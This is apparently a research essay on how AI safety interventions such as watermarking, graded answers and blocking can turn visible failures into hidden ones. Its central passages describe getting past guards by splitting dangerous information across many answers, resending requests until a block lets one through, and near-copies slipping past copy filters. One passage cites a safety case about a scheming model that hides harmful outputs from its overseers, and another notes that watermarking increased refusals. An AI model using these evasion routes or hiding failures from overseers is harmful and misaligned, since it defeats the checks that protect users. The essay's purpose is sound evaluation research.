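Watermarking mostly made Phi-3-Mini refuse more, but an operator who counted only unsafe answers would have concluded that it made the model safer. Measures of fluency would not have revealed the problem either. The changes persisted after Verma and colleagues controlled for perplexity, and picking the most fluent of several answers restored safe behaviour no better than picking one at random.

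The Gumbel result is surprising because that watermark preserves each answer's probability when averaged over all possible keys. The result probably occurs because the operator uses only one key. In a chat, the few tokens before an answer are often the same whatever the user asked, so the key may produce the same random numbers for the first word of every answer. If a model would open with "Sorry" 10% of the time on each of many similar prompts, one key in ten would make it do so on all of them, and the other nine on none.

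These results are compatible with the steady user ratings in the live test of SynthID-Text, a different watermark, because that test measured only overall approval. Steering has a similar hidden drawback when it reduces over-refusal but makes a model more vulnerable to attack.

The researchers generated two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a separate reward model scored highest, which largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. This selection is itself an intervention that uses the reward model as a detector, so the same model's scores would be poor evidence that it worked. The truthfulness test avoided this problem by using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

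### Information that adds up across answers

A failure can also be hidden because no single answer contains it. If a system leaves out the dangerous part of each answer, every answer may pass both a guard and a human reviewer while the collection reveals what each one withheld. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much the answers raise a reader's confidence in a piece of dangerous information:

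$$L = p_{\text{after}}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If a reader starts with 25% confidence in the correct conclusion, reaching 50% counts as a leak of 0.35 and reaching certainty as a leak of 1.39. If each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the leak from $k$ answers satisfies

$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no such dependence, the bound can no longer rule out certainty after 14 answers. It is only an upper limit, so real answers may reveal much less, particularly if they repeat one another.

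An operator can keep the total leak low by allowing each answer to leak less, but this reduces usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a system that returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty one otherwise. This random blocking multiplies both the leak and the usefulness by $t$. If the worst possible answer leaks 1.39 and the operator wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.35 in total, the system can return only about 2.5% of answers. A more selective system can do better only to the extent that honest users and attackers want different information.

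*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves a similar result for copyright. The guarantee in He et al. is a version of near access-freeness, which requires a model to stay close to one that never saw the protected work. In the form Cohen studies, the probability that the model copies a work in response to one prompt is at most $2^k$ times as high as for the other model. If the other model would reproduce a passage with probability $2^{-300}$ and $k = 20$, the limit is $2^{-280}$, which is practically zero.

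That guarantee covers only one answer. Cohen constructs models that satisfy the definition but reveal $k$ bits of their training data with each prompt, so 300 bits would take 15 prompts. The proof shows that the definition permits such models, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

Privacy researchers met the same problem with anonymised data. Even with names removed, a combination of harmless-looking details could identify someone. They responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Cohen proves that training with differential privacy also gives a stronger copyright guarantee if the training data meets a strict condition on duplicates.

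Refusals do not always prevent leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless answers to other requests still carry some information about the secret. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A second model could often identify which of two stories went with the word. Leakage rose sharply with model size in two model families, but vanished when the task was to write a short joke, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. The wording of a fixed refusal message doesn't leak the secret for the same reason, although the decision to refuse can be informative.

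### How blocking compares

Defenders of graded interventions can reply that blocking also lets through whatever its detector misses. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot can block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code, but Ippolito and colleagues found that near-copies with different capitalisation, small errors or altered spacing still got through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a similar gap in guards that stop an answer only after a long run of suspicious tokens. These guards can never stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and this will not show in their overall accuracy scores because most test sets contain few answers that short.

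This reply is correct about selection but only partly answers the objection about displacement. A block does not produce a second answer, so it cannot by itself replace a recognisable failure with a hidden one. But users can cause that replacement by resending the request until an answer passes. If the attempts are independent, that answer has the same $u/(1-v)$ chance of being a hidden failure as one produced by automatic regeneration. Blocking keeps its advantage only if users give up or the operator limits retries.

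Refusals can also hide problems from developers. When a model refuses every test question, as the four that Kapoor and colleagues examined did, developers learn little about what it would write if the refusal failed. *DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for dangerous content that safety training has hidden inside a model, and distinguishes recognising a hazard from supplying a method for causing harm. Graded answers can give developers more to examine, but only if the operator keeps both the original and altered versions. Developers also lose users' reports when answers are secretly weakened.

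A third reply is that milder failures may be worth accepting, as OpenAI's severity data for partial answers suggest. Suppose a hidden failure costs $m$ times as much as a recognisable one, and an intervention displaces a fraction $s$ of the recognisable failures and prevents the rest. The total cost of failures falls if

$$s\,m < 1$$

In the opening example $s$ was a quarter, so the intervention would be worthwhile unless hidden failures were at least four times as harmful as recognisable ones. They could be, if people normally catch recognisable failures before they do harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is much more cautious. It considers a model that deliberately produces harmful outputs where its overseers cannot catch them, and treats every remaining error as the worst possible one. That is reasonable for a scheming model, but for ordinary mistakes it would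 rule out interventions that do much more good than harm.

### A test for displacement

To test for displacement, researchers would give a model the same prompts under four conditions: no intervention, flagged answers blocked, flagged answers regenerated in the ordinary way, and the graded intervention. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of regenerating an answer.

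The detector and an independent judge would then assess every answer. The developers must not have used the judge to train the intervention, set its threshold or choose among its versions. The judge should also work differently from the detector. A second classifier trained on the same labels might share the first one's biases, as the toxicity classifiers did, and a second search for exact quotations would miss the same near-copies. Human experts should check a sample without knowing which condition produced each answer.

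The key figure is the proportion of all answers that pass the detector but fail the judge. Dividing by the number of failures instead would make successful blocking look like displacement, as in the opening table. Researchers should also estimate $s$ by following the answers that the detector flagged in the first condition and recording how many of their replacements fail unnoticed.

Hidden failures are rare, so testing for them requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their rate from 2% to 4%, a test would need about 1,140 answers in each condition. Researchers can reduce the work by oversampling, as Welbl and colleagues did, but they should oversample answers to high-risk prompts where the detector passed the answer, since displaced failures would be there.

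The judge should also check for harms that the intervention was not meant to affect, including refusals of harmless requests and worse answers in some dialects. For partial answers, it should assess sets of answers on the same subject as well as each answer alone. If developers use the results to improve the intervention, the judge is no longer independent, and the next test needs a new judge.
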